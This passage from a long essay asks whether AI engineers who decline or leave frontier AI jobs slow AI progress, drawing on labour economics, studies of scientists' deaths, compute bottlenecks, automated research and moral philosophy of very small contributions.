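The size of the field cancels out in this model, so one person leaving reduces employment by the same amount whether the field has a thousand people or a million. In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Kuhn says the same ratio is also the share of the gains that goes to applicants rather than to firms.

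In a field of 1,000 people where the elasticity of labour demand (e_d) is 1 and the elasticity of labour supply (e_s) is 0.5, one departure raises pay by about 0.07 per cent. This attracts 0.33 of a newcomer, so employment falls by 0.67 of a worker. This case resembles a specialism that takes years to learn and whose employers cut back when pay rises. If e_d is 0.3 and e_s is 2, pay rises by about 0.04 per cent, 0.87 of a newcomer arrives, and employment falls by only 0.13 of a worker. Here many outsiders could do the work, and employers cut few jobs when pay rises. If the two elasticities are equal, employment falls by half a worker.

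If 1,000 departures from a large field would remove 130 jobs, each removes 0.13 of a job on average. Most departures change nothing, but occasionally one more leads a manager to drop a project. Someone who can't tell which kind of departure theirs would be has to go by the average.

Nobody knows the elasticities for AI research. To estimate how employers respond to pay, economists need the supply of workers to change for some reason that doesn't also affect demand, which rarely happens. Even for nurses, whom economists have studied for decades, 80,000 Hours cites one estimate of the supply elasticity to a single hospital of between 1.3 and 3.8, and a later one of 0.1. Combined with a demand elasticity of 1, these would imply a loss of between 0.2 and 0.9 of a nurse for each one who declines a job. We also couldn't safely borrow a figure from another occupation. *The Impact of Labour Demand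 Shocks When Occupational Labour Supplies Are Heterogeneous* (Böhm, Etheridge and Irastorza-Fadrique, 2025) models a labour market in which the supply elasticity differs between occupations.

In a comment on Kuhn's essay, Todd put the usual effect at between 0.2 and 0.8 of a job. In a later podcast, *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020), he guessed 0.5 on average, which his interviewer said sounded "suspiciously convenient". His guess is a reasonable starting point when we know nothing about the job.

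The effect of one person's refusal also depends on whether we consider a single company or the whole field. A single AI company can hire from its rivals by offering slightly higher pay, so its supply of workers is elastic and losing one engineer will hardly affect it. The supply to frontier AI as a whole is less elastic, because the rivals' engineers already work in the field. The elasticity for the whole field is the relevant one for anyone worried about the overall pace of AI, and it makes a refusal look more effective.

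The formula counts workers, but the risk comes from their work. The remaining staff might work longer hours. If a company is short of chips rather than people, losing a researcher will slow it by less than their share of the headcount. Models are also taking over some of the research, as METR found at Anthropic, and a company that can give a departing engineer's tasks to a model may lose very little progress. Economists have measured how much progress in other sciences depends on particular researchers.

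### When the number of posts is fixed

The market model assumes that employers can add or cut jobs, but some can't. In Britain, the number of training places for barristers is more or less fixed, and far more people want one than there are places. If one person declines a place, the number of barristers stays the same. An AI company that has budgeted for exactly ten new engineers this year is in much the same position.

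If someone else takes the job, the only loss is the difference in quality between that person and the one who declined. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) simulates this difference with random applicants. If ability is distributed like height, with most people near the average and nobody many times better than anyone else, the gap between the best two applicants shrinks as more people apply, levelling out at about 0.3 standard deviations. If ability is distributed more like income, with a few people far ahead of the rest, the gap can widen as more people apply. A larger pool includes more people who are nearly as good as the best, but it is also more likely to include someone exceptional. So strong competition for a job doesn't prove that the person who gets it is easy to replace.

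80,000 Hours doesn't know which distribution is closer to the truth. It suspects the differences at the top are large in creative work such as academic research, but it cites some evidence that output is distributed like height even in complex jobs such as medicine. Employers also misjudge applicants, and when 80,000 Hours added such errors to its simulation, the expected differences between candidates shrank.

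When a company hires many people at once, the last person hired and the first person rejected differ less. In the income-like simulation, the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants was a twentieth of the gap between the first and second. But if the best of ten successful applicants declines, the company hires the eleventh instead and loses the whole difference between them, which may be very large, whereas it loses almost nothing if the tenth declines. Most applicants don't know where they ranked, so they can't tell how much the company would lose if they declined.

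### Whether AI companies can easily replace people

80,000 Hours did much to popularise the replaceability argument, and early on used it as a partial defence of taking harmful jobs. It retreated from that position in *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), where Todd apologised for having sometimes presented "a misleadingly simple view" and for being slow to correct it. He pointed out that the argument shows only that a worker's true effect is smaller than it looks, not how much smaller. Even if the effect is half as large as it looks, someone who takes a very harmful job still does a lot of harm.

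In its review of jobs at frontier AI companies, 80,000 Hours says the replaceability defence is weak because the companies select for ability, pay a lot and hire fast. The models above help show how strong each reason is.

Hiring for ability matters most when the number of jobs is fixed. For the reasons just given, it is uncertain how much the person hired outperforms the runner-up, and the difference is probably small for a typical person hired as part of a large group.

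High pay is more ambiguous than 80,000 Hours suggests. It may mean that few people have the skills, so raising pay attracts hardly anyone new. In that case the elasticity of supply (e_s) is low, and each refusal shrinks the field by more. But these companies may also be willing to pay almost anything to keep their teams at full strength. Each refusal then shrinks the field by less, because the elasticity of demand (e_d) is low and the company will outbid some other employer for a replacement. Both are probably true of frontier AI. If both elasticities were 0.3, the field would lose half a worker for each refusal, the same as if both were 3.

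Fast hiring is the strongest of the three reasons. Kuhn, who has worked in software and finance, describes firms, such as the trading firm Jane Street, that set no quota and hire everyone who meets their standard. If a qualified person turns such a firm down, it loses close to a whole worker, because it has already hired the runner-up. In his conversation with Koehler and colleagues, Todd adds that a fast-growing organisation may spend years in this position before it reaches the size it wants, and people often stay in a job for no longer than that.

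Paul Christiano disagreed in the comments on Kuhn's essay, asking how a firm sets its hiring standard. A firm will eventually raise the bar if many good people apply and lower it if they stay away. So a firm that seems to hire everyone good enough may still be responding to supply and demand, only slowly. This seems right over a decade. But if dangerous capabilities are only a few years off, as many people at the companies fear, much of the harm could be done before the bar moves.

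Todd also says that organisations hiring as fast as they can are often short of managers' time, which limits their growth. He doesn't draw the consequence, but if he is right, a junior engineer who declines frees a manager to train the next one, and the person the company can't spare is the manager.

The three reasons don't simply add up, either, because fast hiring weakens the argument from selection. A company that hires faster than its pool of candidates grows takes the best people first, and the remaining candidates become more alike. The faster it hires, the less we learn from its choice of one candidate over the next. Selection is therefore a good reason to doubt the defence when a company has few openings, but when it has many, the good reason is fast hiring.

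80,000 Hours adds that replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor. Christiano had already answered a similar point from Kuhn. If we can't work out what would happen otherwise, he argued, we have no particular reason to assume that one more person taking a job means one more person doing that work. The simple economic estimate remains the best default. Not knowing how the labour market would respond is therefore a reason to attribute part of the harm to an engineer who takes the job, rather than all or none of it.

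Declining the work may prevent a good deal of harm even if others replace most of it. Suppose, to use an invented number, that one extra researcher working for a few years adds one chance in a hundred million to the risk that AI kills all eight billion people. That amounts to 80 expected deaths. If the field loses only 0.13 of a worker when the researcher declines, that still prevents about ten of those deaths.

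### When the defence holds

The replaceability defence works best for someone whose employer has a fixed number of posts and many similar candidates, most of them from outside AI. An accountant or office manager at a frontier company may well be in this position. So might a new graduate who barely got an offer in a year when the company had fixed its number of hires in advance. For these people, premise 4 may be close to false, and anyone who wants them to refuse needs an argument that doesn't depend on their refusal making a difference.

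The argument that someone else will do the work anyway is weak for a researcher with rare skills, a founder, or the person who came up with the idea. It also weakens with experience. If an applicant turns down a place on an oversubscribed degree course, the next applicant takes it, but far fewer people could replace a trained graduate. An employee of several years also knows things about the company's systems that a newcomer would need months to learn.

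Todd suggests that applicants ask a potential employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them. A recruiter has some reason to flatter a candidate, but the answer may still indicate whether the employer would leave the post empty or quickly hire someone else.

Companies use the defence as well. NDTV's *The Insider's Warning*, an opinion piece by the policy adviser Subimal Bhattacharjee, argues that Hinton's sentence "has hardened into a business model". It cites Jacob Coxon, who says people at Anthropic understand the danger but believe that someone less scrupulous will win if they hesitate. The defence is weaker for a company than for most of its staff, because thousands of engineers could fill a typical vacancy but only a handful of companies can train a frontier model. If one stopped, the others would probably carry on and hire some of its people, but one fewer company would be pushing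 the field forward. Each company also points to the others to justify continuing, so the claim that somebody else will do it is true partly because they all believe it.

### Replaceable for harm, irreplaceable for good

People who say that their harmful work would happen anyway often add that the good they do in the same job would not. 80,000 Hours' *The replaceability effect*, an early defence of working in unethical industries, makes this argument about banking. Plenty of people want the job, it argues, so the bank will carry on as before whoever takes it. But a reader of the article probably cares more about ethics than the typical banker, and will make better choices whenever the job allows.

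This is consistent if the person can point to a relevant difference between the harm and the good. MacAskill can do so for Sophie, because many engineers could do her work at the petrochemical company, but hardly any of them would give away most of their pay.

The claim is harder to support for an engineer who joins an AI company to do capabilities work and hopes to make the company more careful. This requires the runner-up to be less concerned about safety, but at a company known for attracting people who worry about AI, the runner-up may worry just as much. The engineer also needs enough freedom to act on the concern, and a new member of a large team may have very little. And if the company chose this engineer for exceptional ability, the engineer's capabilities work is harder to replace.

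A dedicated safety researcher has a better case. Todd told Koehler in 2020 that AI safety was short of people with the right skills and motives, and that almost anyone above a certain standard could find a job. This suggests that a good safety researcher is hard to replace. When there is a runner-up, that person may do useful safety work elsewhere, which makes taking the job more valuable. But the companies now seem just as eager to hire for capabilities work, so a talent shortage alone can't show that safety researchers are harder to replace than capabilities researchers.

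Suppose, with invented numbers, that a job does 10 units of harm through capabilities work and 3 units of good through influence on safety. If only 0.13 of the harm depends on who holds the job, and 0.67 of the good does, then taking it causes 1.3 units of harm and about 2 units of good, and an engineer should probably accept. If the same fraction applies to both, whatever it is, the harm is more than three times the good. An engineer therefore has no case for taking this job unless they can explain why the good depends so much more than the harm on who holds it.

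Critics also need to explain why they assume two different fractions if they tell a safety researcher that someone else would do the work anyway, but blame a capabilities engineer for everything the engineer's models go on to do.

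## How much individual researchers change the pace of progress

An employer can replace a researcher who leaves and still lose the ideas that researcher would have had. Some scholars have tried to measure how far other people make up for that loss by counting discoveries that several people made independently, and by tracking what happened to research after a scientist died or lost a post. Most of their evidence comes from older sciences such as medicine, physics and chemistry, and frontier AI depends far more on expensive chips than most of that research did.

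### How often someone else has the same idea

Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas drew on a list of 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time, according to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?* Robert Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that such cases suggest discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators are working on the problem. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes a stronger hypothesis of his from 1961, that several people could, in principle, make any given discovery. Merton pointed out that many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death, and that other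 scientists made them again.

A list of discoveries that several people made independently can't show how common such cases are, because it leaves out the discoveries that only one person made. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* looks at research that counts both. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent said that someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If the typical respondent was halfway through a project, the chance of being beaten at some point during a project was about 2.5 per cent. Structural biologists deposit almost every protein model in a shared database before publishing it, and more than one team had worked on 2.9 per cent of the proteins there. For American patents, the rate was at most 0.02 per cent.

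Clancy uses these figures to estimate how likely an idea is to stay unpublished if its author drops it. If there is a 2 to 3 per cent chance each year that somebody else publishes it, the chance that nobody does within 20 years is between 0.97^20 and 0.98^20, or 54 to 67 per cent. In one example from mathematics, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years before learning that Soviet scientists, largely cut off from the West, had done a lot of work on problems of that kind.

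This calculation treats all ideas alike, but Clancy thinks independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big. Many important ideas in AI fit that description, because several rich companies are looking for them. Still, a researcher can bring forward a discovery that someone else would eventually make. If rivals have a 50 per cent chance each year of finding a new training method, they will take two years on average. Someone who finds it today therefore brings it forward by an average of two years and, as with Hinton's work, leaves that much less time for safety research.

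### What happens when a scientist disappears

People often leave a field because it is going badly, so if progress is slow after someone leaves, the slowdown may have caused the departure. Economists can largely avoid this problem by studying unexpected deaths, comparing the collaborators of a scientist who died with similar researchers whose collaborators lived.

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) measured how coauthors' output changed after 112 eminent American life scientists died suddenly while still active in research. The coauthors' quality-adjusted publication output fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. It fell most for coauthors who worked on the most similar topics, but no more for those who had worked with a scientist with influence over research funding than for the rest. This suggests that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas rather than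 a patron. Each scientist had 47 coauthors on average, so if the coauthors were equally productive, one death reduced their combined output by the equivalent of two to four researchers' work.

Ordinary inventors matter to their collaborators too. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) used American tax and patent records to study 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger. Eight years later, their surviving co-inventors earned 4 per cent less than they otherwise would have. The survivors' patent output, weighted by how often later patents cited it, was 15 per cent lower. Most of this loss came from inventions that the survivors would have made with the person who died. Senior partners were harder to replace, and when the deceased had earned much less than the survivor, the economists detected no loss.

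After an inventor died, coworkers who had never invented anything with them did slightly better. Jaravel and his coauthors suggest that these coworkers had a better chance of promotion and more access to the firm's resources. Something similar could happen at an AI company, where a researcher who resigns leaves their share of the chips for others to use.

The economist Fabian Waldinger found the same contrast between collaborators and other colleagues. *Peer effects in science* (2009) uses data on every physicist, chemist and mathematician at German universities from 1925 to 1938 to study what happened to those who stayed after the Nazi government dismissed their colleagues. Losing able people from the same department had no measurable effect on a scientist's output, but losing a coauthor of average quality reduced it by about 13 per cent in physics and 16.5 per cent in chemistry.

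All these losses fell on particular people, and a field may keep up its pace while a few of its members fall behind. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), therefore studied whole subfields. They compared those in which 452 star life scientists had worked before dying with similar subfields whose stars survived. The dead stars' collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield, but everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. Collaborators had written only about 11 per cent of the papers to begin with, so the gain outweighed the loss:

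0.11 × (−20.7) + 0.89 × 8.6 ≈ +5.4 per cent

The economists themselves estimated that the total rose by 5.2 per cent, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change. Much of the new work came from outsiders, who seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leading scientist in person. This work was unusually likely to become highly cited.

So a field can lose one of its best people without slowing down, but this should reassure a capabilities researcher less than it seems to. The count leaves out the star's own papers, and the newcomers may have made up for only some of them. The newcomers also came from other fields, whereas an AI researcher's replacement often comes from a rival AI company.

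Azoulay and his coauthors also warn against applying their result to sciences such as high-energy physics, where equipment is so expensive that a few large teams dominate. Frontier AI is now such a field. An outsider with an idea about yeast genetics can probably find a laboratory to try it in, but trying out an idea about training the largest models requires one of a handful of companies to provide the chips.

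These studies are a better guide to the effects of resignations than of declined job offers. The people who died or lost their posts were already established, and Jaravel and his coauthors found that a partnership becomes more valuable as the partners learn to work together. An engineer who declines a job offer hasn't yet formed such partnerships at the company.

### Computing power and people

Losing scientists reduced the output of German science more than losing buildings and equipment did. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared the Nazi government's dismissal of scientists with the damage from wartime bombing. A 10 per cent loss of scientific talent reduced output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much output normally varies), and the reduction persisted. A 10 per cent loss of physical capital reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and output later recovered.

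The balance may be different in AI, where researchers test ideas by training models on scarce chips. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine replacing each employee with 30 digital copies that each thought 30 times as fast, while computing power grew only at its recent rate. The researchers guessed that having 900 times as much labour would make AI progress between 2 and 20 times as fast. Most thought the main constraint would be the time it takes to run experiments, and one said that experiments already had to wait for chips.

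Suppose the pace of progress is proportional to the amount of labour raised to some power, a. These guesses then put 900^a between 2 and 20, so a is between about 0.10 and 0.44. If a company has 1,000 equally good researchers and one leaves, it loses 0.1 per cent of its labour and slows down by 0.01 to 0.044 per cent. Over a year, this delays its work by about one to four hours, even if nobody replaces the person who left.

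The true delay from one departure is probably longer, because the guesses average over a wide range of staffing levels. Extra researchers help a lot when labour is scarce, but by the time a company has hundreds of times as many, they are mostly waiting for chips. Even if progress were fully proportional to labour, one departure would delay it by only about nine hours a year. One person could matter much more than that only if some researchers contribute far more than others.

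Interviews with five people whom the interviewers already knew are a small basis for any estimate. Statistical work has not settled the question either. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) fitted two models to data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. One implied that researchers could make up for a shortage of computing power, but the other, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, implied that they could not.

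Computing power also limits some kinds of work more than others. One of the researchers Forethought interviewed said that fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on chosen examples, used little computing power and was limited more by talent. An engineer who works on post-training may therefore affect progress more than one of many people preparing a very large pretraining run.

### What very high pay reveals

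The New York Times reported in July 2025 that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old AI researcher, about $250 million over four years. Meta clearly doesn't regard its best candidates as interchangeable.

Meta may still expect only a small improvement from each researcher. The offer comes to about $62 million a year, and Meta spent roughly $70 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2025. If one researcher could make that investment a thousandth more productive, the gain would be worth about $70 million, which is more than the salary. Companies with so many chips can rationally pay this much for small improvements, so a huge salary doesn't show that AI would progress noticeably more slowly without the person who earns it.

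Pay also measures what a researcher is worth to one company, which may be more or less than they add to the field. When Meta hires a researcher from OpenAI, some of Meta's gain is OpenAI's loss, and Meta may pay extra because of that loss. But rivals often copy a good idea without paying the person who had it, so a researcher may advance the field by more than any single employer would pay for. The offers are better evidence of how much researchers differ in value. Companies made them to only a few people, which suggests they believe a few researchers are worth many times as much as the rest.

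### Whether a few people made the decisive advances

Some people in AI say that small groups, often following unpopular ideas, made the breakthroughs behind today's language models. The record partly supports them. An earlier estimate found that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) could account for a gain of nearly 7,000 times, and attributed most of it to one change, the switch from an older kind of neural network to the transformer. Eight researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017.

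The next year, Alec Radford and three colleagues at OpenAI built the first GPT model by training a transformer to predict the next word in a large collection of books, then adapted it to other tasks. If Radford had been doing something else, someone would probably have tried pretraining a transformer fairly soon. Other groups were already pretraining older kinds of network on text, and Google released its own pretrained transformer, BERT, four months after GPT. It is less obvious that anyone else would have decided so early to build a version more than a thousand times larger, as OpenAI did with GPT-3 in 2020.

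Someone who proves that an approach works can bring progress forward by more than the time others take to copy it. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later, although OpenAI had not published its method. Many researchers had thought about training models this way before o1, but OpenAI's success showed them that it was worth a large investment. Without that demonstration, DeepSeek might have taken much longer to produce R1.

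### When models do the research

AI models now do much of the work that these estimates attribute to people. Anthropic stated in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*). The code contributed per engineer each day in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. That estimate relies on ratings by the company's own models.

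METR estimates that development at Anthropic was going about twice as fast as in previous years. That is a large effect, but much smaller than a 45-fold increase in code, so code has evidently not been the company's main constraint. Anthropic still has to choose which experiments to run on its chips, a skill that researchers call taste. *TastyBench*, which proposes a way to measure taste in language models, divides it into strategic taste, which includes choosing a good problem, and tactical taste, which includes designing experiments to solve it.

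Models are already very good at the tactical part. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a separate coding agent ran them. Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If progress is limited by the supply of chips, this skill does the most to ease that limit.

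Strategic taste is harder to test, partly because experts disagree about it. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, in which a model has to pick the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. The company estimates that a human researcher would agree with the answers 77 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model it tested, scored 60 per cent, where random guessing would score 50. The test covers only safety research, and newer models may score higher, but the result suggests that people were still better at judging which projects were worth starting.

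Automation could make any one researcher matter less, since a company can give a departing engineer's tasks to a model. Research leaders would eventually matter less too if models learned to choose problems as well as they now design experiments.

Until then, automation could make the people who direct research matter more. Suppose a team makes 10 units of progress a year under its present leader and would make 9 under a replacement. If models double the team's progress in both cases, the figures become 20 and 18, and losing the leader reduces progress by 2 units a year instead of 1. But if the replacement can also ask a model which problems to work on, the gap may shrink to almost nothing.

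Engineers who mainly carry out other people's plans are probably becoming easier to replace, while those who choose the plans are gaining influence. That influence may not last, because models passed the experts at experimental design within a year, and nobody has shown that choosing a problem is a fundamentally different skill.

### Who is hard to replace

The researchers who are hardest to replace are probably those pursuing an approach that nobody has yet shown to work, especially if most of their colleagues think it won't. Few others are likely to be trying it, and a success would show the whole field where to look. Once a company has demonstrated a method, many competent people start copying it, so an engineer who declines to join them delays progress very little.

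A company would also struggle to replace the people who decide how it uses its chips, since their mistakes waste its scarcest resource. Senior researchers in close, long-standing teams are hard to replace too, because their collaborators may be less productive for years after they leave, even if the company as a whole recovers. The effect of losing people who build AI systems to automate research is less certain. Their work could speed up everyone else's, so even a small difference between them and their replacements might have a large effect, but every leading company is working on the same problem.

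Most other technical staff are probably easier to replace, particularly those who write code to someone else's design. Talented newcomers are usually easy to replace at first too, but may become harder to replace. Neither companies nor the graduates themselves know which of this year's graduates will lead an important project in five years. Someone who turns down a junior post may slow progress by a few hours a year or, much less probably, deprive the field of an idea that would have changed it.

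## Whether only substantial contributors need to abstain

Most people who work on AI have neither founded a company nor written a famous paper. If one of them resigned, the next powerful model might arrive an hour or two later. Many people think it excessive to say that anyone has a duty to give up a career for so short a delay, and would limit the duty to those who contribute substantially.

There is a good case for such a threshold. Engineers who abstain can lose a large salary, the benefit of years of specialised training and, for some immigrants, the right to stay in the country, while the effect on the rest of the world is usually too small to notice. If contributions of every size counted, the duty would bind people who use chatbots, electricians who wire data centres and savers whose pension funds own shares in chipmakers. Millions of people would have to make sacrifices, and nearly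 all of them would achieve almost nothing. Someone can accept this argument and still think that a research director should resign.

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about charity. In "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), Peter Singer argued that we should prevent very bad things whenever we can without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. Most people in rich countries would then have to give away much of what they own. Lichtenberg (2010) notes that Singer has since weakened these proposals considerably. But a duty to abstain is easier to satisfy than a duty to give. An engineer can satisfy it by stopping capabilities work, whereas a donor could save another life by giving more, however much they have already given. Most people also think we should accept larger sacrifices to avoid endangering others than to help them. The sacrifice involved in abstaining is therefore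 not enough to justify exempting people whose contributions fall below some threshold, unless those contributions really are small.

### Four meanings of "substantial"

People measure the size of a contribution in at least four ways. Some use absolute expected harm, the size of a harm multiplied by the chance that the contribution causes it. Others use the person's share of the total, like the adviser who counted one more researcher as one part in 6,000. Many ask whether the person is indispensable, meaning that without them the harm would not happen, or would happen much later. A contribution can also be considered substantial if its expected harm is large relative to the sacrifice needed to avoid it.

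These measures can give opposite answers about the same person. A junior engineer on a project with thousands of staff does a tiny share of the work and is not indispensable, but may still add a lot of expected harm.

Judging an act by the person's share of the result leads to mistakes even in simple cases. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined a hundred miners trapped in a flooding shaft. Four people standing on a platform can lift them out, and four are already on their way. You could join them as a fifth, or save ten other people by yourself. If you join, your share of the rescue is twenty lives, but the ten people die and the miners would have lived anyway. In a second version, only you and three others can reach the platform, and you could save fifty other people instead. Your share of the miners' rescue is twenty-five lives, but if you leave, all hundred miners die. Parfit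 concluded that we should compare everything that happens if we act with everything that happens if we don't.

Being dispensable also isn't enough to free someone from blame. In another of Parfit's cases, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither killer was indispensable, but it would be absurd to say that neither did wrong. Asking whether someone is indispensable also reduces how much difference they make to a yes-or-no question. A researcher whose departure would delay a dangerous system by a month is not indispensable to it, but a month might matter a great deal.

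### What one departure might be worth

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how large the expected harm could be. Suppose that 5,000 people contribute equally to a project that will produce a dangerous AI system after 36 months of work, and that one of them leaves at the start. Others replace half of the lost labour, and each 1 per cent cut in labour slows progress by 0.3 per cent. The project then loses half a worker out of 5,000, or 0.01 per cent of its labour, and goes 0.003 per cent more slowly:

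36 months × 0.00003 = 0.00108 months ≈ 47 minutes

Suppose also that a month's delay would give safety researchers enough time to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills 8 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. A month's delay would then save 8 million lives in expectation, and a 47-minute delay would save about 8,600. But the system might save 50,000 lives a month once it arrived, for example by speeding up medical research, so a 47-minute delay would also lose about 54 lives.

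The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Delay from one departure | Expected lives saved by lowering the risk | Lives lost through delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 minutes | 8,600 | 54 |
| 50,000 contributors instead of 5,000 | 5 minutes | 860 | 5 |
| Others replace 87 per cent of the labour | 12 minutes | 2,200 | 14 |
| A 1 per cent cut in labour slows progress by 0.1 per cent | 16 minutes | 2,900 | 18 |
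| 12 months of work instead of 36 | 16 minutes | 2,900 | 18 |
| A month's delay lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points | 47 minutes | 86 | 54 |
| AI would save 5 million lives a month | 47 minutes | 8,600 | 5,400 |

The last row makes the same generous assumption as the earlier calculation about a year's delay, that AI would prevent every death.

The number of contributors, the replacement rate, the effect of labour and the length of the project all change the two totals by the same factor. They affect how much a departure matters, but whether it does good or harm depends entirely on what a month's delay does. With 50,000 lives at stake each month, leaving is worthwhile as long as a month's delay lowers the risk by more than about 0.0006 percentage points, a 160th of the figure in the example.

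A month's delay might instead raise the risk. Suppose the engineer works for the most careful company, and each month it loses makes a less careful rival more likely to build the system first. If this adds 0.15 percentage points to the risk and the extra time for safety research removes only 0.1, a month's delay raises the risk by 0.05 points. Leaving would then lead to about 4,300 expected deaths, in addition to the 54. One person's work matters this much in the example only because the stakes are enormous, so if the engineer is wrong about whether delay helps, leaving could do as much harm as it was meant to do good.

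The example also shows how misleading a share of the total can be. If the overall chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, the expected toll is 800 million lives, and dividing it equally makes each contributor responsible for 160,000 deaths. That is nearly twenty times as many as any of them could prevent by leaving. Yet the same share is only 0.02 per cent of the total, which sounds negligible. An equal split also ignores how much more some researchers contribute than others.

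### Why a tiny effect is not the same as none

Nobody could identify the 8,600 people in the example, and some would say that an effect nobody can detect doesn't count. Glover answers this with a story in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003), a Polish translation of a 1975 paper. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred villagers are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's plate. A week later, the bandits want to do it again but now feel guilty. One of them points out that each plate holds a hundred beans and that nobody notices the loss of a single bean. So each bandit takes one bean from every plate, and they leave believing that none of them has harmed anyone, though the villagers go just as hungry as before.

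Glover concluded that when harm is a matter of degree, an act too small to notice still causes a fraction of the noticeable harm. A bandit who takes a hundredth of a lunch from each of a hundred people has in effect stolen one lunch. Glover contrasted this with elections, where a sharp line separates winning from losing, so a vote may make no difference to who wins.

This shows that small contributions are not zero, but not that they are wrong. Pomona College's course notes *Making No Difference* (2019) record a student's objection that everyone in Los Angeles adds to the smog but nobody adds very much. The student is right, because giving each driver a small part of the harm doesn't show that any of them should stop driving. The bandits differ from the drivers because each bandit's thefts add up to a whole meal. If the worked example is anywhere near correct, an engineer is more like a bandit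 in this respect, because the slight increase in risk falls on everyone alive.

In Parfit's harsher version, a thousand torturers each used to turn one victim's switch a thousand times, until the victim was in severe pain. Now each presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thought each torturer still acts just as wrongly. He believed pain can increase by an amount too small to notice, so each torturer could be adding a little to the suffering of a thousand people.

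Because many people reject that idea, Parfit preferred to appeal to what the torturers do together. On this view, an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it causes none by itself. If that is enough to make an act wrong, the size of an individual's contribution hardly matters, and it is hard to justify a threshold below which people needn't abstain. But this view is closer to complicity than to expected harm, and an engineer can't use it to work out how much good resigning would do.

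### Triggers and buffers

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, tried to explain such cases without appealing to groups or to pain that nobody notices. His main example is a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he sells 25. Most customers have no effect on the order, but a customer who doesn't know how many chickens the shop will sell that day has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more. On average, buying one chicken therefore causes the farm to raise one more. If the butcher instead orders T chickens after every T sales, the chance is 1 in T and the average is still one.

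Kagan thinks the torture machine works the same way. Suppose someone asks the victim after each switch whether it hurts. If no switch made a noticeable difference, the victim would still answer "no" after the thousandth, when the pain is excruciating. So at least one switch must make a noticeable difference, and any torturer might be the one who flips it.

An AI company could resemble the butcher. Suppose it releases models only at nine in the morning. A delay of 47 minutes will usually change nothing, but about one time in thirty it will make the model miss its slot and come out a day later, so the average delay is still 47 minutes. Even a whole day will probably not matter, unless a safety team finds a fatal flaw that day. The expected lives saved in the worked example come from a very small chance of this kind, so the engineer's resignation will almost certainly save nobody.

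In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*, Budolfson (2018) argues that Kagan's averages often fail in practice. He imagines that Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of every month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and gives the rest to a neighbour who burns them in a stove. Richard would print 25,000 the next month if sales ever went above 18,000. Anyone who knows the business knows that sales will almost certainly stay well below that trigger, so buying one more T-shirt has practically no expected effect on how many Richard prints. Budolfson thinks real supply chains usually contain enough waste and spare stock to absorb one customer's choice. Similarly, switching off the lights in one house doesn't measurably change how much electricity a power station produces.

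Kagan accepts that someone who knows they are nowhere near a trigger has no reason of this kind to hold back. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much slack real systems contain, and AI companies have some. If a company fixes a release date months ahead and leaves two weeks to spare, a delay of 47 minutes will not move the date. If researchers are already waiting for chips, a colleague's departure may not slow them down either.

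But slack in an AI project is often less wasteful than Richard's unsold T-shirts, because a team that finishes early may use the spare time to start on the next model. Frontier companies are also racing each other and have strong reasons to release a model once it is ready. An employer that pays someone several hundred thousand dollars a year presumably thinks their work makes a difference to the project. Budolfson's objection is a reason to reduce the estimate of 47 minutes, perhaps by a lot for someone on an overstaffed team. It would justify an estimate close to zero only for people who know enough about their project to be confident that it could easily spare them.

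### Whether individuals have any such duty

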